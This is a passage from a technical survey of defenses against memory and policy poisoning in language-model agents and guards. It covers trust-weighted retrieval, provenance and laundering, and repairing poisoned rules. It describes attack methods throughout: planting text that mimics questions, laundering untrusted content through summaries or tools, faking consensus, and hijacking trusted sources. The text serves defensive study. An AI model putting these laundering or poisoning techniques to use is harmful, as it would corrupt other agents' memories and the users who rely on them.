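Aegis's screen rejected none of the 360. With a language model as its last stage, the screen caught 83.2% of the prompt injections in one benchmark, so it was not weak. It also wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. The paper's summary gives a false alarm rate of 1.5%, but according to its tables, that figure is for a version without the language model, and that version caught only 62.0% of the injections.

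Karunanidhi argues that a better screen would not help, because a false statement can look exactly like a true one. To reject the wrong number of playlists, the screen would already need to have the right number. The experiment tested only one screen, but this argument applies to any screen that checks only the text.

Some bad guard rules are easier to recognize. Anyone who knows how offices work can see that a rule against ever adding people to a channel is too broad, and Noor and Jiang's broadness check relied on this. A false report that a web domain is harmless is more like the playlist count, because nothing in its wording shows that it is false.

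Some defenses calculate a trust score from the text. The score in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) depends partly on a search for dangerous code and known attack phrases, and partly on whether an answer matches the dataset's labels, which a deployed system doesn't have.

An attacker may also be able to write text that earns a high score. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) had a language model rate statements by how certain they sounded. Confident false statements averaged 0.96 out of 1, and hedged ones averaged 0.25. Singh designed both the rating system and the false statements, so other systems might do better, but any attacker can choose to sound confident.

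A model that looks for untrustworthy memories can discard good ones too. Bhowmik (2026) tested this in *The Price of Safety* on conversations with no attacker. The model judged each retrieved memory without seeing the question or the conversation the memory came from. It dropped 2.2% of the memories, which affected 14.9% of questions. A blind audit of 50 dropped memories found good reason to drop only two. The assistant's accuracy did not measurably change, but it retrieved ten memories per question. Losing one rule would probably do more harm to a guard that retrieves only three.

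### Adding trust to the search score

Aegis also ranks memories partly by how much it trusts the channel they arrived through. A simplified version of its score is

score(m) = w_s · sim(q, m) + w_t · τ(m)

Here sim(q, m) is the similarity between the question q and the memory m, and τ(m) is the trust value of the memory's channel. The weights w_s and w_t set how much similarity and trust count. The full score has other terms, such as one for age.

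Text from websites, tools and other agents is untrusted and gets a trust value of 0. The user's own chat history gets 0.7. The value depends only on the channel, so a true statement from a website still gets 0.

Suppose a genuine memory g comes from the user, a planted memory b comes from a website, and the other terms are equal. The genuine memory ranks higher if

w_s · sim(q, g) + 0.7 · w_t > w_s · sim(q, b)

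which is the same as

sim(q, b) − sim(q, g) < 0.7 · w_t / w_s

The right-hand side is the largest similarity advantage that trust can offset. Aegis's default weights were w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, so trust could offset an advantage of at most 0.7 × 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.175. But the planted exchanges reused the wording of the questions, which made them 0.32 more similar to the questions than the genuine evidence was.

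The default trust weight had no measurable effect. The assistant answered 31.7% of the questions correctly, only two questions more than with no trust term, and planted text still filled 20% of the places. Karunanidhi had chosen the weight by intuition, and the released product used it by default.

### What a higher weight did

Karunanidhi then raised w_t to 0.35 and lowered w_s to 0.45, which let trust offset a similarity advantage of 0.544. The table shows the share of questions the assistant answered correctly with different material in its memory.

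| What the memory contained | No trust term | Default weight | Higher weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison, with all other text trusted | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| Poison, with 18.7% of the memory harmless but untrusted | 31.7% | Not tested | 70.0% |
| No poison, but the needed evidence untrusted | 85.8% | Not tested | 4.2% |

In the original test, only the poison had the untrusted label, so the label identified the attack. Adding harmless untrusted text removed this advantage, since about 94% of the untrusted text was then harmless. The higher weight still raised accuracy from 31.7% to 70.0%. However, none of the harmless untrusted text contained an answer, so the assistant lost nothing when the search ignored it.

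It is unclear why the higher weight helped more in this test than in the original one. Karunanidhi points out that the higher weight also removed irrelevant text that might have distracted the assistant. But that text had filled only about one of the 15 places, which seems too little to explain the difference between 47.5% and 70.0%.

When the evidence was untrusted, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%, and the search did not return the evidence for any question. With the higher weight, an untrusted memory can outrank a trusted one only if its similarity to the question is more than 0.544 higher, so even a perfect match, with a similarity of 1, ranks below every trusted memory above 0.456. Each chat history had about 250 exchanges, evidently enough for trusted ones to fill all 15 places.

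An attacker could exploit this by getting useful information into the memory through an untrusted channel, and an overcautious administrator could do the same damage by accident. The assistant did at least say it didn't know in 96.2% of its answers, which is better than confidently giving a false answer.

Few real systems would have all their evidence labeled untrusted. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so that a system with a tenth of its evidence in untrusted memories would fail to answer about a tenth of the questions it could otherwise answer.

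The higher weight did not keep out all the poison, either. In the original test, planted text still filled about 1.3 of the 15 places (8.8%). Yet in the test with harmless untrusted text, none of it reached the assistant. A text written to imitate the question is more likely to overcome the penalty than an honest text from the same channel.

Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight would work well in this kind of score because the texts in the memory were so similar. That conclusion is based on two tested weights and the calculation above. A weight that offset slightly more than 0.32 might have stopped this poison while still allowing some untrusted evidence. But the attacker had not tried to optimize the text, and one who did could probably gain a larger advantage. The operator would then have to raise the weight again and exclude more honest material.

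### Reserving places for untrusted material

Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many search results can come from untrusted text, without lowering that text's score. A search that returns 15 memories might reserve three places for the best untrusted matches and give the other 12 to trusted text. Poison could then fill at most three places, however well it matched the question, and trusted text could not push out all the untrusted evidence. Karunanidhi did not build or test this.

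The limit on untrusted text would probably have to be strict. The attack that reduced accuracy to 30.0% used three of the 15 places, so a limit of three would have changed little. A limit of one would admit at most one planted exchange, but honest untrusted evidence could lose that place to text designed to win it. During an attack, the limit would thus protect trusted material better than honest untrusted evidence.

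SED already limits how many of its three places one family of policies can fill. Le and colleagues introduced this limit so that a large family would not take all three. A limit based on source would be a similar change, but reserving even one place would take up a third of the total.

### Why a lower weight worked for Membrane

Choi and colleagues reported a much better result with Membrane, which searches its memory by ranking each cell on its similarity multiplied by its weight. When an attacker wrote cells directly into the store, giving unvetted cells a weight of 0.1 instead of the full 1.0 lowered the false refusal rate from 32.1% to 10.8%, the same as with a clean memory. The search no longer retrieved any planted cells.

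This was an even harsher exclusion than Karunanidhi's. Membrane converts the cosine similarity between a request and a cell to a scale from 0 to 1:

s = (1 + cosine) / 2

A weight of 0.1 reduces the score of an unvetted cell that matches a request perfectly from s = 1 to 0.1. A vetted cell scores higher whenever its cosine with the request is above −0.8, as it is for almost any pair of texts. Membrane would therefore retrieve unvetted cells only if it had too few vetted ones to fill the places.

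The results differ mainly because the systems excluded different things. In Membrane's test, every low-weight cell was planted and every genuine cell had full weight, so the guard lost nothing useful. Choi and colleagues did not test a memory in which the only rule about a new attack was unvetted, which would be the equivalent of Karunanidhi's test with untrusted evidence. In that case, the guard would probably never see the rule.

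A milder reduction could have much the same effect. At a weight of 0.7, a perfect unvetted match would tie with a vetted cell with a cosine of only 0.4. The researchers tested only 1.0 and 0.1, so it is unclear whether any weight in between would limit planted cells without hiding good ones.

Membrane's weighting also applies to only one route into the memory. Cells that its own planner and writer create get full weight, even if they are based on feedback from an attacker. When Membrane revises a cell, the new version keeps the old weight. Giving unvetted cells less weight would therefore not stop an attacker who submits false feedback or causes an incident that leads the guard to write a bad rule itself.

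*Forget to Improve* (2026) tested an agent that ranked its memories by usefulness and found that provenance blocked the poison when the labels identified it. About 80% of injected entries succeeded without a provenance term and none succeeded with one, because the system rated every injected entry below its trust threshold.

Missing source labels can make the same defense useless. Bhowmik tested a provenance check meant to block text from anyone except the user. The dataset did not record where text came from, and the software assumed that all of it came from the user, so the check never blocked anything. Membrane similarly gives full weight to cells written directly into its store if nothing records their origin.

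Aegis is more cautious and gives text of unknown origin a trust value of 0.5, compared with 0.7 for the user's chat history. But even with the higher weight, that 0.2 gap would offset a similarity advantage of only about 0.16 (0.2 × 0.35 / 0.45), half the advantage the planted exchanges had.

### Counting reports by their source

A system can also use trust to decide how much each report counts toward a conclusion. Singh tested this with a memory that estimates the probability of each possible answer and updates it with every new report. The reliability of a report is

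r = min(trust in the channel, confidence of the wording)

Confident wording therefore can't make a report more reliable than its channel allows. In a simulation, four trusted reports supported the true answer and an attacker added up to 50 false ones through a channel with a trust value of 0.2. The attack never succeeded against the system that weighted reports by trust, but a system that followed the majority gave the wrong answer every time once there were ten false reports.

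If only two answers are possible, each report multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by r / (1 − r), where r is the trust value. At r = 0.5 the multiplier is 1, so the odds stay the same however many reports there are. At r = 0.2 it is 0.25, so each report makes its own claim less likely. This fits Singh's finding that the defense held against any number of reports at trust values up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55.

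The drawback comes from the same calculation, which treats a true report from a distrusted source as evidence against what the report says. When Singh sent genuine corrections through a channel with a trust value of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average. These were artificial tests in which Singh assigned each channel its trust value and the attacker could not fake a higher one.

LiSA could give less weight to users' reports from new or anonymous accounts, which would make it harder for one person with five accounts to activate a broad rule. But honest complaints from these accounts would also count for less, and the people who send them may be the first to notice that a rule blocks legitimate work. Setting the reliability no lower than 0.5 would at least prevent an honest complaint from counting as evidence for the rule it disputes.

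### What a guard would stop learning

The published tests do not measure how source weighting affects the rules a guard writes from live attacks, so its effect on those rules can only be inferred. A personal assistant can ignore most websites and still learn a lot from its user. A guard cannot ignore untrusted sources as easily, because evidence of new attacks usually comes from them. SED learns only from successful attacks, so it would have almost nothing to learn from if it excluded untrusted material.

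Giving these lessons a low weight could have nearly the same result. A new attack often resembles an old one, so the memory may contain several trusted rules on the same subject. Those rules could fill all the available places and exclude the one rule that describes what is new about the attack.

Source labels also can't separate good lessons from bad ones when both come from the same incident. The membership attack on SED led to both narrow and over-broad rules, and a penalty based on source would have treated them alike.

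Restricting sources makes more sense for permissions than for prohibitions. A guard may have to learn about attacks from attackers, but it can often learn what to allow from the company's staff and internal documents. An operator could let a stranger's email lead to a new prohibition but never a new permission, and test each new prohibition on legitimate requests. The restriction would not stop over-broad prohibitions, but it would close one way to make the guard more permissive.

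### Who decides what has been vetted

Dash and colleagues recommend recording the origin of each memory so that a system can rank untrusted entries lower or quarantine them. For a guard, this works only if good entries can later leave quarantine. Ordinary use can't show which entries are good if the search never retrieves them, as happened to the low-weight cells in Membrane.

Someone therefore has to decide when a rule deserves full weight. If a language model decides by reading the rule, the guard again depends on a content screen, which has the same trouble recognizing false claims, so the reviewer needs evidence from outside the rule's text.

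That evidence is often available for a reported attack. A company can run a jailbreak against a test copy of its model and see whether it works. It is harder to verify that a whole category of requests is harmless, because one safe example is little evidence about the rest. Even a confirmed attack doesn't justify the rule that a guard draws from it, as the membership attack on SED showed, so the reviewer also has to check what the rule would block.

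Sangfor's staff can confirm every threat because there are only a few each month, but a busy service running SED could produce far more rules than a small team could review. The operator would then have to delay many useful rules or let an automated test approve them.

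## Can an attacker fake a trusted origin, and can a bad rule be traced and removed?

Giving untrusted sources less weight helps only if the guard can identify where each rule came from. An attacker can try to hide a rule's origin by laundering, or passing untrusted material through a trusted step so that it seems to have a trusted origin. When testing Aegis, Karunanidhi assumed that an attacker could not raise the trust level of planted text, but acknowledges that laundering casts doubt on this assumption.

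### How untrusted text gains a trusted origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways to launder text in an agent's memory:

- The agent summarizes the text. It saves a note in its own words, and the note looks like the agent's own work.
- A trusted tool repeats the text. The agent gives the tool material that the attacker controls, and the same claim comes back as the tool's output.
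- Several sources seem to agree. The attacker plants one claim in several places, and the agent treats the repetition as confirmation.

A guard that writes its own rules routinely summarizes text from outsiders. At the letting agency, a stranger's email led the company's own software to write a rule about door codes. If the policy memory records only the rule's author, the rule looks as trustworthy as any other. Membrane has this weakness because it gives full weight to every cell that its own writer creates.

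Even without an attacker, agents sometimes record permissions nobody gave them, according to evidence cited in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026). The paper studies laundering that occurs when software shortens a long conversation.

### Louck's theorem

Louck ranks the authority of a memory item as untrusted, agent or trusted, from lowest to highest. A defense D assigns one of these levels to each item x. If τ is a series of laundering steps, the defense is malleable when, for some x and τ,

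D(τ(x)) > D(x)

In other words, laundering alone can raise an item's authority.

The aim is to stop untrusted memory from causing a consequential action, such as a payment, a changed setting or a data transfer. An exception applies if at least k independent trusted sources support the action or the user approves that exact action. Louck proved three results for a model with three memory slots, up to two sessions and k = 2:

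1. A defense that relies on an item's content, or on a history inferred from its content, is malleable and can allow a forbidden action.
2. A system that does not fix an item's origin when it enters memory can also allow a forbidden action.
3. A system is safe if it sets authority by origin and raises it only through k independent trusted sources or the user's fresh approval.

For the third result, software checked all 3,270 states that the model can reach. Louck also gives an argument for memories of any size. Software verified the argument's main step on the small model, and Louck proved the rest by hand.

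The first result is unsurprising, since an attacker who controls everything a defense checks can control its verdict. The result does not rule out defenses that use a history that software records reliably as events happen. Louck's defense, TMA-NM, needs such a history because it gives each note the lowest trust level of anything the agent used to write it, and each tool output the lowest trust level of the tool's inputs.

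The theorem also assumes that a monitor always labels the origin correctly, by using an authenticated channel and ignoring what the text claims about itself. An attacker who takes over a trusted channel can still get false labels into the memory, so Louck requires two sources.

Louck tested TMA-NM and other defenses on eight models. The table shows how often the attacker's action went ahead, and how often each system approved legitimate actions that had enough trusted support.

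| Defense | Direct attacks | Laundered attacks | Legitimate actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Judging the content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Tracking derivation | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In a test on three models, making the content judge strict enough to stop every laundered attack also made it block every legitimate action. The strictest setting that approved all legitimate actions let through 25.9% of the attacks.

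TMA-NM's perfect score depends partly on the monitor having supplied correct origin labels in the test. The experiment is good evidence that the rule works with accurate labels, but it does not show how easily a real attacker could corrupt them.

The guarantee also covers only some of the harm a poisoned guard can do. If a planted rule allowed the letting agency's assistant to email a door code, TMA-NM could stop the email, but it would have no consequential action to check if the rule made the assistant refuse the office manager. Louck explicitly excludes attacks that only influence an agent's answers, so an over-broad prohibition could still cause harm.

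### One attacker posing as several sources

TMA-NM gives no weight to a hundred web pages that repeat a claim, because none of them is a trusted source. An attacker with many false identities therefore gains nothing unless some of them are trusted.

Two trusted sources count separately only if they have different cryptographic identities, belong to different organizations or administrative domains, and get their data from different places. A company's supplier register and a bank's confirmation service might qualify, but two services from one vendor would not.

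Louck tested attacks that take over trusted sources. When two sources were required, taking over one never worked, but taking over two independent ones worked 67% of the time. Requiring a third source reduced that to 0%. Taking over two sources in the same domain also worked 67% of the time against a simple count of sources, but never against a monitor that accounted for their connection. The monitor needs information about such connections, and companies may not know all the dependencies their suppliers share.

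This approach is hard to apply to LiSA, which learns from ordinary users' reports. It would stop one attacker with five accounts from activating a rule, but it would also stop five honest users unless the company could verify them.

A guard could instead require reports from visibly different sources. Chen and colleagues describe a preliminary test on agents that learn skills, in which this check blocked all 25 poisoned skills whose support came from a single group of records. But the test assumed the system already knew which records belonged together, and the survey warns that coordinated attackers may be able to imitate diversity.

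### Storing a claim but limiting its use

TMA-NM determines how much authority an item has. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also takes into account how the agent would use it. Its example is a product review claiming that a user's team has already approved the product. The claim is useful if the user asks what the review said, but it should not influence which product the agent recommends for the team.

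SAFE-Mem sorts claims into five kinds, from weakest to strongest:

description < attribute < preference < rule < permission

It also records the strongest kind that the source is entitled to establish. A web page can establish only a description, whereas the user's own message can establish a permission. The claim's usable level is the lower of the two:

level(c) = min(kind(c), authority(c))

SAFE-Mem uses a language model to classify the level of claim that the user's request needs, then retrieves only claims that reach that level. If the request needs anything stronger than a description, the claim's source must also have authority over the person concerned.

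Li and colleagues tested this on MPBench, Dash and colleagues' benchmark of attacks on agents' memories. SAFE-Mem still stored the planted claim in 38.0% of attack cases with GPT-5.6-terra and 57.6% with GPT-4o-mini. It rarely used those claims, as the next table shows.

| Model | Planted claim retrieved without a defense | Planted claim retrieved with SAFE-Mem | Attack success without a defense | Attack success with SAFE-Mem |
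|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 30.2% | 1.1% | 26.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.7% | 2.8% | 49.8% | 6.2% |

SAFE-Mem did not make the agents more forgetful. GPT-5.6-terra recalled what users had explicitly asked it to remember 86.3% of the time with the defense and 75.9% of the time without it.

A strict version of TMA-NM had a similar attack success rate on GPT-5.6-terra, 2.7%, but the agent recalled only 9.6% of what users had asked it to remember. Louck had found no loss of legitimate actions but had tested only those with enough trusted support. In MPBench, users' requests to remember something often arrive alongside a web page or document, and strict TMA-NM withholds everything derived from the mixture. SAFE-Mem labels each sentence separately, so it can keep the user's request.

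The researchers then rewrote every attack to exploit SAFE-Mem's design. They falsely attributed some versions to the account owner, added a false request to remember the text to others, and presented others as harmless background or as consistent with existing policy. The strongest version raised attack success on undefended agents by 7.8 to 20.0 percentage points, depending on the model. With SAFE-Mem, no version raised it by more than 1.4 points, and no planted claim rose above the level of a description.

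Repeating a claim did not help attackers much against SAFE-Mem either. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks that used five copies succeeded 7.5% of the time against SAFE-Mem and 68.1% against A-MemGuard, a defense that looks for consensus among memories. Li and colleagues say the copies became the consensus, since attacks with three copies succeeded against A-MemGuard only 36.0% of the time. But the success rate without any defense also rose, from 45.1% to 76.5%, so the five-copy cases were harder to resist anyway. With GPT-5.6-terra, A-MemGuard did slightly better against five copies than against three.

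Withholding a claim is safer than showing it with a warning. When the researchers gave the agent the blocked claims, labeled as descriptions, attack success rose from 2.6% to 6.2% on GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2% to 19.6% on GPT-4o-mini.

SAFE-Mem still depends on a language model to decide what a request needs. GPT-5.6-terra agreed with human reviewers 94.0% of the time on whether a request needed only a description or something stronger, and GPT-4o-mini agreed 85.3% of the time. An attacker can also persuade the user to endorse a claim, or plant a false fact that needs no special authority.

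### What these labels would do to a guard

Neither defense has a published test on a guard's policy memory. SAFE-Mem would class a guard's policies as rules or permissions, which a stranger's email cannot establish. SED would therefore store the attack as a description but could not act on a new policy until an employee approved it. This would stop the door-code rule from taking effect automatically, but SED could no longer learn without human approval.

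Limiting authority to the person who has it may be more practical. Li and colleagues tested this approach, called SAFE-Mem, on an agent that answers questions about patient records from a memory shared by several users. One user planted material to make the agent retrieve the wrong patient's records for another user. The agent still wrote the wrong code for 72.4% of the victim's questions, but SAFE-Mem blocked all of it before it ran. Without the check on whose authority applied, 44.4% of the attacks ran.

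LiSA could similarly apply a user's report only to that user's requests until someone confirmed it. A false report meant to cause refusals would then affect only the attacker. But this would not be safe for reports that grant permission, because an attacker who wants a door code needs permission only for their own request.

### Deleting a written rule

If a bad rule still gets through, it is fairly easy to find and remove when the rules are written down. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system for reviewing contracts in which one question wrongly asked whether information had to be marked confidential at the time of disclosure. Reviewers reworded that question without retraining a model or changing the rest of the system.

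Deleting a rule can also remove useful protection. SED's broad rule about channel membership still stopped the attack that had led to it, so an operator should replace it with a narrower rule. Noor and Jiang did not test removing the broad rule by hand. SED's organizer may have merged the rule with others or used it to write a parent rule, so deleting the original might leave part of its effect.

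Experiments on other agents' memories suggest that it is difficult to remove poison without damaging harmless memories. In *MemSecBench* (2026), repairs removed the poison in 86.3% of successfully poisoned cases, but harmless memories survived intact in only 62.5%. A guard that loses good rules during a repair could become vulnerable again to the attacks those rules blocked.

Removing all the bad entries may not undo their effects. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent with three poisoned memories that all supported the same wrong answer. Several repair methods deleted all three, but the agent still gave the wrong answer. It gave the right answer after a method that also repeated the affected steps of the task.

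To delete bad entries, an operator first has to find them. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a standard format for agents' memories, tested recovery on a store with 30 poisoned entries, some of them laundered. It scored each method by

recovery = H(poison removed, useful memory kept) × resistance to the poison's return

where H is the harmonic mean. Doing nothing and wiping the whole store both score 0. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036, and the most effective help came from provenance records and restoring an earlier state.

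The operator can restore an earlier copy, known as rollback, without tracing individual rules. But if the poison entered three weeks ago, rollback also removes every good rule the guard has learned since then. The operator can recover some of those rules by reprocessing the trusted reports, if the system kept them.

### Rebuilding rules without the bad reports

Deleting a false report should remove its effect on LiSA's local rules at the next refresh, because LiSA regenerates those rules from the stored cases each time. Deletion may not be enough to correct the broad rules, because LiSA keeps their original drafts and only groups and merges them again.

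The operator would have to find every draft that lists the false report as a source. LiSA links each draft to all the reports from the same day, so one false report would make all of that day's drafts suspect. The operator could delete them and have the model write new ones from the remaining reports. Writing rules took an average of about 2,700 tokens (short pieces of text) per report, so redoing one day's drafts should take little compute.

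Kim and colleagues did not test this kind of removal. The new drafts might differ from the old ones even where the false report had no influence. LiSA carries over evidence from later use only when a rule's wording stays the same, so a good rule could lose some of its support if it is reworded. Any false report that the operator missed would also influence the new drafts.

### Tracing everything that came from a source

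Chen and colleagues propose a more general procedure. The operator first quarantines the suspect material and records what the system derived from it, because deleting the material immediately could destroy the evidence. The operator then repairs or removes the derived items, such as summaries and skills, and checks that none of them still affects the system. At the letting agency, the items derived from the stranger's email would include the record of the incident, the rule about door codes and any rule that SED merged with it.

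The survey covers 683 papers but found little evidence on repairing descendants. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers to test it. The tests used deleted, corrected and outdated information, with no attacker, but a poisoned source would leave the same kind of descendants.

MemoRepair keeps a graph that links each item to everything the agent made from it. When someone withdraws an item, the system follows the links and immediately takes all of that item's descendants out of use. It then tries to rebuild them from the remaining material and puts each new version into use only after that version passes a set of checks.

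Six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items in use. With complete records, MemoRepair left none, which follows from its design. After deletions, however, it restored only 22.4% of the descendants it classified as repairable on one benchmark and 5.1% on the other. A guard with similar results would be free of the bad source but lose most of the rules that had drawn on it.

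Small gaps in the records had large effects. The measured results closely match a simple calculation in which each item depends on a chain of 19 links and escapes withdrawal if any link is missing. If a share p of links is missing, the share of items left in use is

1 − (1 − p)^19

| Links missing | Items left in use, measured | Items left in use, calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
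| 1% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 62.3% |

The number 19 comes from fitting the results, so the real chains may have a different length. A guard's chains could be much shorter. With three links (email to incident record, incident record to rule, and rule to merged rule), the same calculation leaves about 3% in use when 1% of links are missing. But laundering makes missing links more likely, because a summary often leaves out its source.

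### Why a retrained guard is harder to clean

A guard that learns by retraining stores the effect of poisoned examples in its weights, so deleting the examples does not change the guard. Zhao and colleagues showed this with a small trained component inside an agent. Cleaning up only the stored items raised the component's score for suppressing the withdrawn material from 8.7% to 12.5%. Adjusting its weights as well raised the score to 86.4%. Retraining it on the remaining material raised it to 91.8% but took 8.4 times as much computation as the weight adjustment.

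Retraining works only if the company finds the poison first. *Potion* (2024) points out that any planted examples left in the data will poison the new model too. The paper tests a method for removing the poison's effects from image classifiers when only some of the planted examples are known. The method lowered accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method, but it has not become a standard repair for language-model guards.

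Adjusting a model's weights may not remove the effect of poisoned examples, even when every poisoned example is known. *MUBox* (2025) tested several weight-adjusting methods on image classifiers, using a complete list of the poisoned examples. Success varied with the attack and the method, and two methods that preserved the classifier's accuracy failed to remove the effect of mislabeled images.

Sangfor trains a fresh copy of its base model at each update, so its engineers could remove the bad examples and train again. Ming and colleagues did not test this on poisoned data.

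Rapid Response would also need a record of which submission produced each variant, so that the company could remove all the variants of any bad submission it found. But if the company found only 12 of the 18 poisoned submissions in Huang and colleagues' experiment, about 20 poisoned examples would remain, and the retrained guard would learn from them again.
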